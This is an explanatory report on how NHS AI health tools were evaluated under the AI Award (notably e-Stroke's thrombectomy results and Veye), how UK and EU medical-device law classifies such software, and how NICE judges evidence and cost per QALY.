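The interim results showed more thrombectomies. Brainomix's chief medical officer called them "very impressive" in a company announcement. The advisory group was less sure, because thrombectomy was becoming more common across the country, and it asked the evaluators to investigate this in their final report.

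The final results appeared in a journal in December 2025 as *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, by Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues. The study compared 26 hospitals in the evaluation with all 81 other English hospitals that admitted stroke patients. It covered two 14-month periods, one before any evaluation hospital had the software and one after all of them did.

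| Stroke patients who had a thrombectomy | 26 evaluation hospitals | 81 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 to February 2020 | 376 of 16,345 (2.3%) | 1,431 of 90,143 (1.6%) |
| January 2022 to February 2023 | 751 of 16,179 (4.6%) | 2,410 of 92,310 (2.6%) |
| Rise in percentage points | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Later rate divided by earlier rate | 2.02 | 1.64 |

(The patient totals that the paper prints beside these rates appear to leave out the people who had the operation. The table adds them back, which reproduces the paper's percentages.)

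At their old rate, the evaluation hospitals would have carried out about 372 operations in the second period, so a simple before-and-after study would credit the software with the other 379. But the rate also rose elsewhere. If the evaluation hospitals had merely matched that growth in proportion, they would have carried out 612:

extra operations = 751 − (2.30% × 1.645 × 16,179) = 139

If they had instead gained the same number of percentage points as the other hospitals, they would have carried out 538:

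extra operations = 751 − [(2.300% + 1.023%) × 16,179] = 213

We can't know which of these assumptions is closer to the truth. Under either one, the national rise accounts for between 44% and 63% of the apparent benefit, so the advisory group was right to ask about it. Some benefit remains, and chance is unlikely to explain it. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a thrombectomy grew 24% more at the evaluation hospitals than elsewhere (95% confidence interval 8% to 43%).

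The comparison has two flaws, which may bias the result in opposite directions. First, the 81 comparison hospitals were not matched to the 26 evaluation hospitals. Before the software arrived, the evaluation hospitals carried out more thrombectomies and gave clot-dissolving drugs to 15% of patients, compared with 10% elsewhere. They may have been stronger stroke services whose lead would have grown even without the software.

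But many of the 81 other hospitals were also buying AI. Five used stroke software at the end of the first period and 56 at the end of the second. Wilkinson (2025), in *NHS AI tool doubles life-saving thrombectomy rates for stroke patients*, described them as "hospitals without the software", but if rival products count, fewer than a third were without it by then. A comparison with hospitals that had no AI might have shown a bigger effect.

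Nagaratnam and colleagues also compared patients within the evaluation hospitals. After the software was introduced, staff used it for 54% of patients. Of these, 5.9% had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the rest. After adjustment for age, severity and other factors, the odds of thrombectomy were 57% higher with the software. A further method of balancing the two groups reduced this to 29%.

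These figures are weaker evidence than the comparison between hospitals, because a doctor who already suspects a large clot has more reason to send the scan to the software. The paper's results for clot-dissolving drugs suggest that this happened. Patients whose scans went through the software had about twice the adjusted odds of receiving the drugs. If the software had caused that difference, use of the drugs at the evaluation hospitals should have risen compared with other hospitals. Instead, it fell from 15.0% to 13.2% at those hospitals and from 10.0% to 9.2% elsewhere.

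Other results fit the way the software is supposed to work. The association with thrombectomy was stronger at local hospitals, which have fewer specialists, than at specialist centres. Patients transferred from local hospitals for the operation left after a median of 128 minutes with the software and 192 without it. Doctors' choice of patients could have affected these figures too.

The evidence on recovery is limited. At discharge, 47.1% of patients in the software group had little or no disability, compared with 45.6% of the others, and 10.5% of each group died in hospital. The researchers could not study recovery at six months because the national registry recorded it for only 22.6% of patients.

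The evaluation programme probably led to more thrombectomies, but its data can't separate the algorithm's effect from that of the image sharing, staff training and other improvements that came with it. Four of the paper's authors, including the corresponding author, worked for Brainomix and had share options, but the evaluation body and clinicians independent of the company carried out the analysis. NeuroNews' *Brainomix announces increased thrombectomy rates at UK centres using its AI software* had earlier given larger increases, of 115% at the evaluation hospitals and 65% at 73 others, compared with 100% and 62.5% in the final paper.

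According to Brainomix's summary of Health Innovation Oxford and Thames Valley's *Final evaluation report of e-Stroke* (2024), the financial benefit was 1.25 to 1.4 times the cost of implementing the software. The Lab's evaluators estimated a much higher ratio, about 35 to one, for an unnamed tool in urgent care.

By the end of February 2023, 21 months before the final evaluation report, 82 of the 107 hospitals already had stroke AI of some kind. The study therefore came too late to inform most of the decisions to install the software, though it could help hospitals decide whether to keep it.

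### The chest-imaging tool that clinicians did not use

Another evaluation ran into trouble much earlier. NHS England does not name the product, which analysed chest images. The evaluators planned four pieces of work:

- a comparison of the tool's output with experts' readings of the same 200 scans
- interviews with clinicians and patients
- a trial at eight hospitals, of which four would install the tool and four would not
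- an economic model based on the results of the trial

The company was slow to find hospitals for the trial. Two joined, but they sent fewer images than expected. Feedback also indicated that clinicians were not using the tool's output to guide care, so the trial would have been a poor test of the tool's effect.

The evaluators replaced it with a retrospective study. They would run the tool on past cases, compare its output with clinicians' decisions at the time, and link both to the patients' outcomes. They would also ask 60 clinicians how they would use the tool and what they would do if they disagreed with it. The evaluators put the money they saved towards finding out what had stopped hospitals from using the tool.

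The new design could show whether the tool would have flagged a cancer that a radiologist missed, but not whether the radiologist would have acted on the alert. Clinicians' answers to a hypothetical question are weak evidence of what they would do, especially when their colleagues had ignored real alerts, and an economic model based on those answers would be uncertain too. NHS England warns that a study redesigned like this may no longer satisfy NICE, so the company might have to pay for another one.

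Low use is still a useful finding, because a tool can be accurate on 200 test scans and yet have no effect on patients if staff don't trust it, don't have time for it or don't need it.

### Accuracy and differences between patients

Several teams checked accuracy for themselves. They asked a machine-learning expert to examine how the company had designed and trained its algorithm, or compared the algorithm with clinical experts. Some got different results from the company's, and some found ways to make the algorithm more accurate. In one evaluation, radiologists noticed that the technology had difficulty detecting nodules next to a blood vessel.

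NHS England does not identify the products with different results or report the size and direction of the differences, so the finding is hard for a buyer to use. Accuracy varies between hospitals, so a difference doesn't show that a company misreported anything, but it is a reason for hospitals to be wary of relying on the company's figures alone.

The evaluations did less to establish whether the tools worked equally well for everyone. NHS England asked every team to consider patients' characteristics in all eight domains, but did not make this a domain of its own. Some but not all teams planned separate analyses by characteristics such as race or age. Only two of the 13 projects shared a specific question about differences between demographic groups. NHS England now suggests a separate domain on health inequalities.

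The e-Stroke paper adjusts its main analysis for age and gender, which helps to make the two groups of patients comparable. It reports the software's effect separately for local hospitals and specialist centres, but not by gender, age or ethnic group. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the results whether the extra thrombectomies were evenly spread across these groups.

### Veye and the other published results

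The Veye study, called INPACT, was designed to measure how the software changed radiologists' decisions about lung nodules. Hardian Health announced in 2021 that 20 more hospitals would install Veye, six of them would take part in the evaluation, and results would follow in 2022.

*Early experiences of integrating an artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support system* (Farič, Hinder and colleagues, 2023) reports the interview part, which covered 22 clinicians and other hospital staff, 12 patients with chest conditions and five outside experts. Staff found Veye easy to use because its results appeared in the system where they already viewed scans. They said it was faster than measuring nodules by hand and reassured them that they had not missed any.

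Experienced users checked Veye's suggestions critically and made up for its known weaknesses, while novices used it differently. One radiologist said that colleagues who had grown confident in the software would "not necessarily do their usual extremely in-depth checks". This saves time, but if the software misses a nodule, the radiologist may miss it too. Interviews can identify that risk but can't measure how often it happens. The sample may also have favoured Veye, since the researchers found their first contacts through the company's project manager and 27 clinicians did not reply to invitations.

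The clinical part of INPACT was still running when its team commented on NICE's assessment of lung-nodule software. NICE's *DAR comments table and EAG response* records the team's preliminary finding that close to 31% of patients scanned for other reasons had nodules. NICE's assessors had tested values only up to 24%. The difference mattered commercially because their model showed the software to be better value where nodules were more common. NICE found too little evidence to say which of the competing products, including Veye, was best for lung cancer screening.

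Later research outside the Award has added some evidence on costs and reporting times. *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic* (2026) reports a cost saving over standard care when a service used Veye's measurements to direct patients to a virtual clinic. In a before-and-after study of 39,323 chest scans in Rotterdam, median reporting time fell by more than three minutes, according to Hall (2026) in *Chest CT AI Software Facilitates Nearly 15 Percent Reduction in Reporting Time*. But reporting time for emergency scans rose by 7.1%, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site. Reporting times and clinic costs don't measure whether doctors found more cancers early, which was the main hope for the product in 2021.

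Like e-Stroke, Veye spread to more hospitals during its evaluation. It was in 40 NHS hospitals by the time Farič and colleagues published their interviews, and it is now sold as DeepHealth Lung.

Buyers have no central place to look up the results for the other 11 products. NHS England intended the evaluations to inform NICE, the UK National Screening Committee and local purchasing decisions. But its public page about them, *Evaluation for Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health and Care Award*, directs readers to the general lessons and does not list the individual final reports. A trust considering one of these products has to search the journals or ask the supplier, which has an interest in sending favourable results.

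## Medical-device law: what counts as a device and how much proof each class needs

Companies could already sell the Phase 4 products when the AI Award's hospital studies of them began. To be sold, any product that was a medical device had to meet the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which cover software as well as syringes and scanners. A product's intended purpose determines whether the Regulations apply. It also determines the product's risk class, and therefore whether an approved body has to assess it.

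The Regulations are based on a European directive from 1993. The EU's replacement rules took effect in May 2021, after the UK had left, so Great Britain kept the old ones. Northern Ireland follows the current EU rules, and the MHRA enforces device law across the UK. The MHRA acknowledged in *Chapter 10* (2022), part of a response to a consultation on reform, that the Regulations had few provisions aimed at software or AI. Amendments that took effect in June 2025 tightened manufacturers' duties to monitor devices after sale, according to the law firm Freshfields in *UK medical devices regulation*. They did not change the device classes or the evidence a manufacturer needs before sale.

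### Intended purpose

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate disease in people, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service's *All developers' guidance*. The definition also covers injury and disability, the investigation or alteration of the body, and contraception.

The manufacturer sets out its intentions in an intended purpose statement, which describes the product's structure and function, its intended patients and users, and where it will be used. The legal test also covers the labelling, instructions and advertising, so a company can't avoid device law by calling its app a wellness product in the instructions while advertising it as a way to detect cancer.

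This test is harder to apply to products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In February 2026 the MHRA discussed the problem with companies, clinicians, patient representatives and others at a workshop that was part of the AI Airlock, a programme that tries out regulation on real products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports the delegates' views, which are not MHRA policy. Delegates thought advice to walk 10,000 steps a day was usually lifestyle advice but might be medical advice for a patient taking an obesity drug.

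Numan, a company at the workshop, treats its AI health coach as a wellness tool outside device law. The company planned to add personalised explanations of blood test results. Delegates thought the coach would come close to counting as a medical device once it interpreted a customer's own data to help manage, diagnose or treat a condition, or once Numan claimed that it could.

Delegates also argued that a product's actual function and risks should decide whether the law covers it, even if it carries a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice". This would depart from a test based on the manufacturer's claims. The argument is somewhat persuasive for language models, because they can give a diagnosis their maker never intended. But a test based purely on function might also classify a general chatbot as a medical device whenever it answered a question about a rash. Regulators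 would then have to decide how much medical use a general product can have before device law applies.

### Whether administrative tools are devices

The AI Award funded three products for administrative work, and the case for treating each as a medical device differs. DrDoctor predicts who will miss an appointment. Its manufacturer has a good argument that the product has no medical purpose, because it predicts attendance rather than disease, even though a missed appointment can harm a patient.

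RITA and eHub are harder to classify because they sort GP referrals and requests for GP appointments. Software that separates requests for repeat prescriptions from requests for sick notes is administrative. But if it ranks patients by how urgent their symptoms appear, it is estimating risk and influencing when they receive care. According to the NHS Innovation Service, software that influences decisions by calculating risk is likely to be a device.

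A patient with cancer whom such a tool puts at the bottom of the list may suffer as much from the delay as from a missed diagnosis, even if the tool is sold as an efficiency product. The manufacturer can argue that the tool diagnoses nobody and that staff can change the order, but that defence is weak if staff mostly accept the ranking.

The technology trade association techUK has the opposite worry. It has warned of "over-classification of AI as 'medical device'" and asked the MHRA to clarify how the rules apply to low-risk uses. The concern is reasonable for software that fills appointment slots. If a product falls outside the definition of a medical device, device law does not require its manufacturer to produce a clinical evaluation or monitor the product, although the NHS clinical safety standards can still apply.

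### How the rules assign a class

Once a product counts as a device, the manufacturer applies the classification rules to its intended purpose.

| Class | General level of risk | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Low | The manufacturer, with an approved body only for sterile or measuring features |
| IIa | Medium | An approved body, which audits the company's quality system and samples its technical files |
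| IIb | Medium | An approved body, which samples the files more closely |
| III | High | An approved body, which also examines the design of each product |

The class of most diagnostic software depends on whether it "allows direct diagnosis". Software that does is in Class IIa, and if no other rule applies, the software is in Class I. Software that monitors vital signs can be in Class IIb if a sudden change in them would put the patient in immediate danger, and software that controls another device takes that device's class.

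The MHRA considers a device to allow direct diagnosis if it makes the diagnosis independently or provides decisive information for it. A claim that the device can perform a clinician's diagnostic tasks, or help a clinician perform them, is also enough. For a device used by the public, indicating a possible diagnosis may be enough.

The severity of the disease hardly affects this test. A tool for identifying eczema and one for identifying melanoma, a skin cancer, can both be Class IIa, although a wrong answer about melanoma is far more likely to kill. The rules were written mainly with physical harm from equipment in mind, but diagnostic software usually causes harm indirectly, when someone acts on its output.

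Separate rules for in vitro diagnostics cover software that analyses samples from the body, such as Paige, which examines prostate tissue. Manufacturers assess most of these products themselves, except listed tests, such as those for HIV, and tests that patients use at home. The law firm Reed Smith describes this framework as "widely regarded as outdated". The MHRA's *An update on our plans for med tech regulatory change* (2024) proposed four risk classes, from A to D. Manufacturers with a certified quality system would still assess most class B products themselves.

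### One skin tool with four purposes

Suppose a company makes an app for photographs of moles. The first version is a *photo diary*, which stores a user's pictures beside general articles about skin. It is probably not a medical device, because it doesn't assess moles and the company makes no medical claims for it.

The company then offers dermatologists a *comparison viewer*, which lines up pictures of the same mole from different dates so that the doctor can look for changes. The viewer is a device because its purpose is to monitor disease. The company could argue for Class I because the doctor interprets the pictures. But if the company also writes in its brochure that the viewer "helps dermatologists diagnose melanoma", it is claiming that the viewer supports a diagnostic task, which points to Class IIa even if the code has not changed.

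Next the company adds an algorithm and sells the product as an *adviser for GPs*, which tells the GP that a mole looks like melanoma and suggests a referral. This helps the GP make a diagnosis, so the product is in Class IIa and an approved body has to be involved. Finally, the company sells the algorithm to the public as a *home checker*, which tells a user that a mole may be melanoma. This would probably be Class IIa too, because even a tentative diagnosis can put a product in that class when the user is not a clinician.

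| Purpose | Likely class in Great Britain | Who assesses it | Main evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo diary | Not a device | Nobody under device law | None under device law |
| Comparison viewer | I, if the company makes no diagnostic claim | The company | It lines up images correctly and does not distort size or colour |
| Adviser for GPs | IIa | An approved body | Sensitivity and specificity for the kinds of moles and skin that GPs see |
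| Home checker | IIa | An approved body | The same for the public's moles, plus evidence that people can take usable photographs and understand the result |

The adviser and the home checker are in the same class but need different evidence. A study of patients whom GPs had already referred would not show how the home checker performs among people whose moles are mostly harmless. No doctor will have looked at the mole, so the company would also need to consider what happens when the home checker wrongly reassures someone.

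Small changes of wording can also matter. Delegates at the workshop thought "You have this disease" probably made a product a device, but they did not see "You may have this disease" as medical advice, because it leaves the decision to the user. This fits poorly with the MHRA's view that an indicative diagnosis may be enough for a product used by the public. Adding "may" might therefore not keep the home checker out of Class IIa, let alone outside device law, and the user could react to either sentence in the same way.

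### What a clinical evaluation report contains

A manufacturer has to carry out a clinical evaluation in every class, including Class I. It sets out the results in a clinical evaluation report, which normally covers:

- the device, its intended purpose and the claims that the company makes for it
- the condition and how clinicians currently diagnose or treat it
- how the company searched for evidence and judged its quality
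- the data on safety and performance, including unfavourable results
- whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and what remains uncertain
- who carried out the evaluation and how the company will update it

Evaluators usually divide the evidence for software into three parts. The first is whether the software's output has an established link to the disease, for example whether changes in a mole's shape are associated with melanoma. The second is whether the software processes its input correctly and reliably. The third is whether the output is accurate enough in the intended patients to be clinically useful. Good evidence on the first part cannot make up for a gap in the third, because an association between mole shape and melanoma does not show that a particular algorithm detects melanoma.

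Under the 2002 Regulations, the company can use published literature, its own clinical investigations or both, so it may not need to run a new trial. High-risk and implantable devices normally need a clinical investigation unless the company can justify relying on existing data. In some cases it can argue that laboratory testing is sufficient without clinical data.

To use literature about another product, the company must show that the two are equivalent. Guidance written for the 1993 directive compares them in three respects:

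- **Clinical:** the condition, the patients, the users and the purpose
- **Technical:** the design, the method of operation and, for software, the algorithm
- **Biological:** the materials that touch the body, which rarely matters for software

Equivalence is easier to establish for a physical instrument than for machine learning. Two manufacturers can make needles from the same steel and to the same dimensions. But tools that assess the same kind of skin photographs for the same purpose may have been trained on different patients. One could perform well on dark skin and the other badly, and their general design would not reveal this. An earlier version of the same product is a better basis for comparison, provided the company can show what changed, but retraining can still alter how the tool performs for particular groups.

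For a Class IIa diagnostic tool, a company might therefore rely on literature about the disease and its own test of the tool on stored images. The product could legally reach hospitals before any clinician had used it in routine care. A large test on images from many hospitals can establish accuracy well, but it doesn't show whether clinicians use the tool or whether patients then do better, which were among the questions studied under the AI Award.

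### What the marks tell a hospital

The UKCA (UK Conformity Assessed) mark shows that a manufacturer has declared compliance with the 2002 Regulations. The CE mark does the same for European rules. If an approved body has assessed the device, that body's four-digit number appears beside the UKCA mark. The CE mark likewise appears with the number of any notified body, the European equivalent, that assessed the device. A mark without a number normally means that only the manufacturer assessed the device, so a buyer can identify a self-declared device without seeing the technical file.

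Neither the mark nor registration means that the MHRA examined the product. The mark covers only the intended purpose. If a hospital let patients use the GP skin adviser at home, the company's evidence and declaration would not cover that use.

Most manufacturers have kept using the CE mark since the UK left the EU. One reason was a shortage of UK approved bodies, according to Reed Smith. Another was that ministers kept postponing the date when Great Britain would stop accepting CE marks, most recently to 2028 or 2030 depending on the device. The government will now accept CE-marked devices indefinitely, according to Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026). More than 90% of all devices registered for use in the UK carry the CE mark, though the share among AI tools could be different.

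### Self-declared Class I

A Class I manufacturer prepares the technical file, including the clinical evaluation, and signs a declaration that the product complies. It then registers the product and applies the mark. The MHRA can investigate later and act against a company that chose the wrong class, but usually no outside expert has to read the file before the product reaches patients.

In September 2026 the national commission found that many AI-enabled devices enter the market through self-registration, and that this limits understanding of their risks and benefits to patients. It also thought that some may need more oversight before anyone uses them. The health technology news site HTN reported the findings in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

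A company that self-declares its product may have a thorough clinical evaluation on file or almost no evidence, and an outsider who sees only the mark and the register cannot tell which. A hospital that asks to see the file may be refused.

An AI product may be in Class I because it does something simple, because the old rules underestimate its risks, or because its maker has misread the rules. Companies also have a financial reason to describe their products modestly, since Class I spares them the cost and delay of assessment by an approved body. Better enforcement would deal with companies that apply the rules wrongly, but ministers would have to change the rules to deal with risky products that are correctly in Class I.

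A product can also move into a higher class if it gains new functions. TORTUS, an AI note-taking tool that its maker has declared Class I, would probably need a higher class if it began to support diagnosis.

Some delegates at the MHRA's workshop worried that companies use Class I registration for commercial advantage. They suggested that the MHRA explain publicly that a device's class is not a "quality stamp" or a guarantee of safety. Buyers could easily misread the word "registered", particularly because the MHRA's database also contains products that an approved body has examined.

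Doubts about evidence extend beyond Class I. HTN reported that, in research for the commission, 61% of respondents thought the current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient, and 73% disagreed that the framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance. These figures measure confidence in the rules, not how many products are unsafe or poorly tested.

### How the EU classifies the same software

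Rule 11 of the EU's current Medical Device Regulation sets the classes for software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if such a decision could lead to surgery or a serious decline in someone's health, and in Class III if it could lead to death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body's processes is in Class IIa or IIb, and all other software is in Class I.

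Under this rule the comparison viewer would probably be at least Class IIa, because dermatologists use its information to make a diagnosis. The adviser for GPs and the home checker could be Class IIb or III, because a missed melanoma can be fatal. Under the old British rules, the class depends mainly on how directly the software contributes to a diagnosis, while under Rule 11 the class also depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do.

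The EU's definition of a device also explicitly includes the prediction and prognosis of disease, which the older definition does not mention. The practical difference may be small, because the NHS Innovation Service already treats software that produces a prognosis as likely to be a device.

The two systems affect each other because Great Britain accepts the CE mark. A company that wants to sell the comparison viewer in both Germany and England would need a notified body to review it for Germany, and the English hospital would benefit from that review. A company selling only in Great Britain could use the UKCA mark and assess the viewer itself. Two hospitals in England might therefore buy similar viewers, only one of which has had an outside review.

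A CE mark does not show which European rules a product has met, because some older devices can still be sold under the 1993 directive during a transition period. A buyer should check the declaration of conformity to find out. A notified body examines the manufacturer's evidence more thoroughly for a higher-class device, but the device may not have been tested in a trial, and much of the evidence may still come from stored images.

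### Planned changes to the British rules

On 8 May 2026 the MHRA published the draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 for comment (MHRA, 2026). The MHRA lists changes to definitions, classes, software, manufacturers' claims and the use of equivalence. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the regulations would bring Great Britain close to the current EU system (*UK Medical Devices Reform*). Another law firm, Hill Dickinson, expects stronger evidence requirements and says that some products may move to a different class (*Update to the medical devices regulatory regime*, 2026).

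If the final rules follow the EU's approach to software, many self-declared AI tools would need an outside assessment for the first time. This would address much of the commission's concern, but it could create a queue if there are still too few approved bodies. Companies would have some time to prepare. The draft's provisions on access to the British market would start about six months after the Regulations, according to Trotter and Read in *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*.

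Stricter British rules would have less effect on CE-marked products. According to Hill Dickinson's *MHRA*, an update from spring 2026, the MHRA has proposed a separate route for those that British rules put in a higher class than European rules do. Without such a route, a company could avoid the higher British class by using its European approval.

The government also wants the power to replace approved bodies on the domestic route. Under an amendment to the Health Bill, manufacturers could in future need a licence from the MHRA itself, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026). The MHRA would then need enough specialists to assess evidence that approved bodies now review. The amendment would only allow ministers to create this system, so it would not by itself require any AI tool to have a licence.

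The commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system based on clinical risk and on how a product changes over its working life. The system should also address the known weaknesses of self-declared Class I while remaining proportionate for low-risk products. The MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) says the agency will consult in 2027 on which AI products should count as devices and how to classify them. Some manufacturers could therefore have to reconsider a product's class twice, first under the draft Regulations and then under rules designed for AI.

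## How NICE judges whether an AI tool is worth using

NICE assesses whether a product improves care and is worth its price, which a conformity mark does not show. It does this through its Evidence Standards Framework and its guidance on particular products. Hospitals can usually decide how much weight to give either. But under a route available since April 2026, a favourable NICE verdict on a digital product can oblige the NHS to pay for it.

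### The Evidence Standards Framework

NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2018) sorts products into three tiers by what they do. NICE expects more evidence where the potential risk to patients is greater. The framework covers most digital products that the NHS might buy, but not software built into a medical device such as a scanner. It is guidance that no law requires buyers to use.

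| Tier | What the product does | Example | Standards that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saves money or staff time, with no measurable effect on individual patients' health | Electronic prescribing that gives no advice about individual patients | 17 |
| B | Helps people to communicate, keep a health diary or find general health information | A symptom diary | 20 |
| C | Informs decisions about care, diagnoses a condition or treats it | Software that analyses brain scans after a stroke | 21 |

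Nine of the 21 standards cover design, including safety, data quality and user involvement. Four require the company to describe the product's purpose, how the service works now, how the product would change it, and what effects to expect. Three cover performance, two cover cost, and three cover what a hospital needs to install the product and train its staff. Only tier C products have to meet the standard on effectiveness. Tier A products are also exempt from three design standards, which cover health information, credibility with UK professionals and safeguarding vulnerable users.

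NICE added requirements for AI in August 2022. A company whose product learned from patient data should identify the datasets it used, give their size and explain how it established the right answer for each case. It should show how closely the people in the data resemble the intended patients, and describe what it did to stop the algorithm working less well for some groups. Because an update can change performance, the company and the buyer should also agree how to measure performance over time and whom to tell if it gets worse.

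NICE considers how severe a disease is, which British device law hardly does for diagnostic software. NICE accepts less uncertainty about a tool's performance where a wrong or late diagnosis could cause death or lasting disability. A tool for melanoma should therefore need stronger evidence than one for eczema, even if both are Class IIa devices.

The August 2022 text is out of date in places. It gives June 2023 as the last date for relying on a CE mark, a deadline that ministers repeatedly postponed and then dropped. NICE expected to update the text next after the MHRA reformed the rules for software, and that reform is still unfinished.

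### What diagnostic and administrative tools have to show

Software that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays is in tier C, so NICE expects at least one high-quality study of it in a setting relevant to UK care. The study can measure accuracy against a trustworthy reference, such as a biopsy, or agreement with the tests that doctors already use. NICE generally finds studies more informative if they compare the tool with current care and if researchers plan them in advance instead of working from old records.

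Good accuracy alone does not show that a diagnostic tool is useful. The company may have to link the tool's results to other research on what happens to patients after a diagnosis, and that research can concern a different product. NICE sets a stricter standard for software that treats a condition. The company needs a study in which patients receive the treatment, preferably a randomised trial if suitable.

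The X-ray company should also show that a UK pilot went well, which for AI can include a period in silent mode. The company needs to analyse how the product would affect the buyer's budget and, if the product is expensive for that buyer, provide a full cost-effectiveness analysis.

A tool that schedules non-clinical staff belongs in tier A, where the requirements are lighter. Its maker can run a pilot instead of a study of effectiveness, and the evidence for the pilot may include a statement from the hospital that hosted it. The maker can also use a simpler comparison of costs with the existing system, but the tool still has to meet the standards on safety, data and bias.

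A company cannot put a product in tier A just by calling it administrative. NICE places a triage system in tier C if it uses individual patients' health data to guide care, or affects decisions about care or access to it. Two of the AI Award's administrative products, RITA and eHub, sort referrals and appointment requests, so they would probably need evidence of effectiveness even if their makers could argue that they are not medical devices. DrDoctor, which predicts missed appointments, looks more like a tier A product. But if a clinic used its predictions to double-book certain patients, tier A would be harder to defend because the product would be affecting those patients' access to care.

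The framework has no pass mark, such as a minimum accuracy or number of patients, and buyers have to decide what counts as a high-quality study. Two hospitals could apply the same standards to the same product and disagree. The framework would give a good list of questions to the panel members who told Ramsay and colleagues that they couldn't confidently compare AI bids, but those members would still have to judge the answers.

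For products that are still gathering evidence, NICE suggests a shorter list of 16 standards. It omits the standards on effectiveness, real-world results, budget impact, cost-effectiveness and the ability to handle large numbers of users. The company still needs any applicable regulatory approval and an agreed plan for collecting data. NICE intends the list for programmes that study products during early use, not as an easier version of the full framework for ordinary hospital purchases.

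### How NICE evaluates products itself

NICE also issues guidance on particular products, usually several competing ones at a time. Since July 2025 a single HealthTech programme has covered devices, diagnostics and digital products, including AI. An independent committee makes the recommendations, normally after an outside academic team has reviewed the evidence. Companies can't withdraw a product just by asking, and a company that does not answer NICE's questions may get a worse result. Defining the scope takes about 10 weeks, and assessing the evidence takes another 12 to 30 before the committee meets.

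The programme's manual (NICE, 2025) describes three kinds of assessment. In a *routine-use* assessment, NICE considers whether a product is ready for widespread use. In an *existing-use* assessment, it compares similar products that the NHS already buys, partly to find out whether the more expensive ones are worth the extra money. The third kind is early value assessment, which NICE now calls *early-use* assessment.

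In an early value assessment, the committee considers whether there is "plausible potential" that the product will meet an important need and offer value for money. It does not need proof that the product works. It then considers whether the NHS can manage the risks while better evidence is collected. The committee should be more cautious if hospitals would have to spend a lot and could not recover the money if the product were later rejected.

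| Verdict | What it means | Who may pay |
|---|---|---|
| Use while further evidence is generated | Hospitals may use the product if the planned evidence is being gathered | The NHS, from core budgets |
| More research is needed | The product is not ready for routine use or funding | The company, research funders or the NHS from non-core money |
| Should not be used | The product will not meet the need or offer value for money | Nobody |

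A conditional recommendation normally lasts three years. NICE lists the uncertainties that matter most, and the company has to arrange the research and find money for it. NICE checks with the company after six months that work has begun, then asks about progress at 12 months and every year after that. It can withdraw the recommendation if the company stops taking part, if a serious safety concern arises or if the research will not answer the main questions. Otherwise, it evaluates the product again for routine use.

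### When the NHS has to pay

A recommendation in HealthTech guidance does not oblige anyone to buy the product. A NICE board paper describes this guidance as having "no associated funding requirement". After a conditional recommendation, a hospital may buy the product from its ordinary budget or decline to buy it. A recommended AI tool may therefore be available to patients in one area but not in the next.

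The obligation comes with a different process, the *technology appraisal*, which NICE has long used for medicines. In *Accelerating innovation*, NICE said it would extend appraisals to digital products from April 2026, putting them "on a legal par with medicines". It also said that medical devices would no longer need to save money to be recommended. Through the new route, the National HealthTech Access Programme, NICE says a small selection of high-impact products will receive funding and become available across the NHS.

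NICE announced the first two topics in February 2026: a capsule sponge test for oesophageal cancer, and AI for identifying prostate and breast cancer. NICE has since published a draft scope, *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), for an appraisal of software that helps pathologists examine prostate tissue. Paige, one of the AI Award products, does this kind of work.

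This appraisal is separate from NICE's work on AI for prostate MRI scans. In October 2026, NICE recommended five products that help radiologists detect prostate cancer on those scans, according to National Health Executive's *NICE backs AI prostate cancer detection tools for NHS use*. NICE assessed these products through the HealthTech programme, so the recommendation apparently doesn't come with a duty to pay.

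### Cost per quality-adjusted life year

NICE measures health benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One year in full health is one QALY, and so are two years at half of full health. To judge value for money, economists divide the extra cost of a product by the extra QALYs it produces:

cost per QALY gained = (cost with the tool − cost without it) ÷ (QALYs with the tool − QALYs without it)

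Suppose a hospital pays £80,000 a year for software that helps read chest X-rays. False alarms lead to £70,000 of extra CT scans, while earlier treatment saves £30,000. Because of the software, five people start cancer treatment earlier. On average, each lives 1.25 years longer at 80% of full health, which is one extra QALY per person.

(£80,000 + £70,000 − £30,000) ÷ (5 × 1.25 × 0.8) = £120,000 ÷ 5 = £24,000 per QALY

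In HealthTech guidance, committees generally regard a cost below £20,000 per QALY as good value. Between £20,000 and £30,000 they want an increasingly strong case, and above £30,000 the case has to be stronger still. They consider how certain the estimate is, what benefits it leaves out and how the product would affect health inequalities.

The range for technology appraisals rose to £25,000 to £35,000 in April 2026. NICE says the increase covers health technologies only if they go through an appraisal. The software in the example would therefore be below the range in an appraisal but inside it in ordinary HealthTech guidance. It's hard to see why the same health gain should be worth more to the NHS on one route than on the other. The difference may be temporary, since NICE is waiting for the government to decide whether to extend the change. Ministers can now direct NICE on its standard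 threshold under regulations that the UK government (2026) laid before Parliament in March.

The threshold is meant to reflect what the NHS gives up when it spends money on something new. If the hospital could have improved patients' health more by spending the £120,000 on extra nurses, buying the software would leave patients worse off overall. But NICE's old range did not come from measurements of that loss, and the new one followed a government decision to improve access to treatments. Both ranges are better understood as policy choices than as estimates of the true value of a QALY.

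Small changes in the inputs can also change the answer a great deal. If only three people benefited and nothing else changed, the software would cost £40,000 per QALY. With four it would cost £30,000, and with six £20,000. A *switching value* is the value of an input at which the decision would reverse. Switching values are useful for AI because companies often release new versions, and NICE can state in its guidance what performance later versions must maintain to remain good value.

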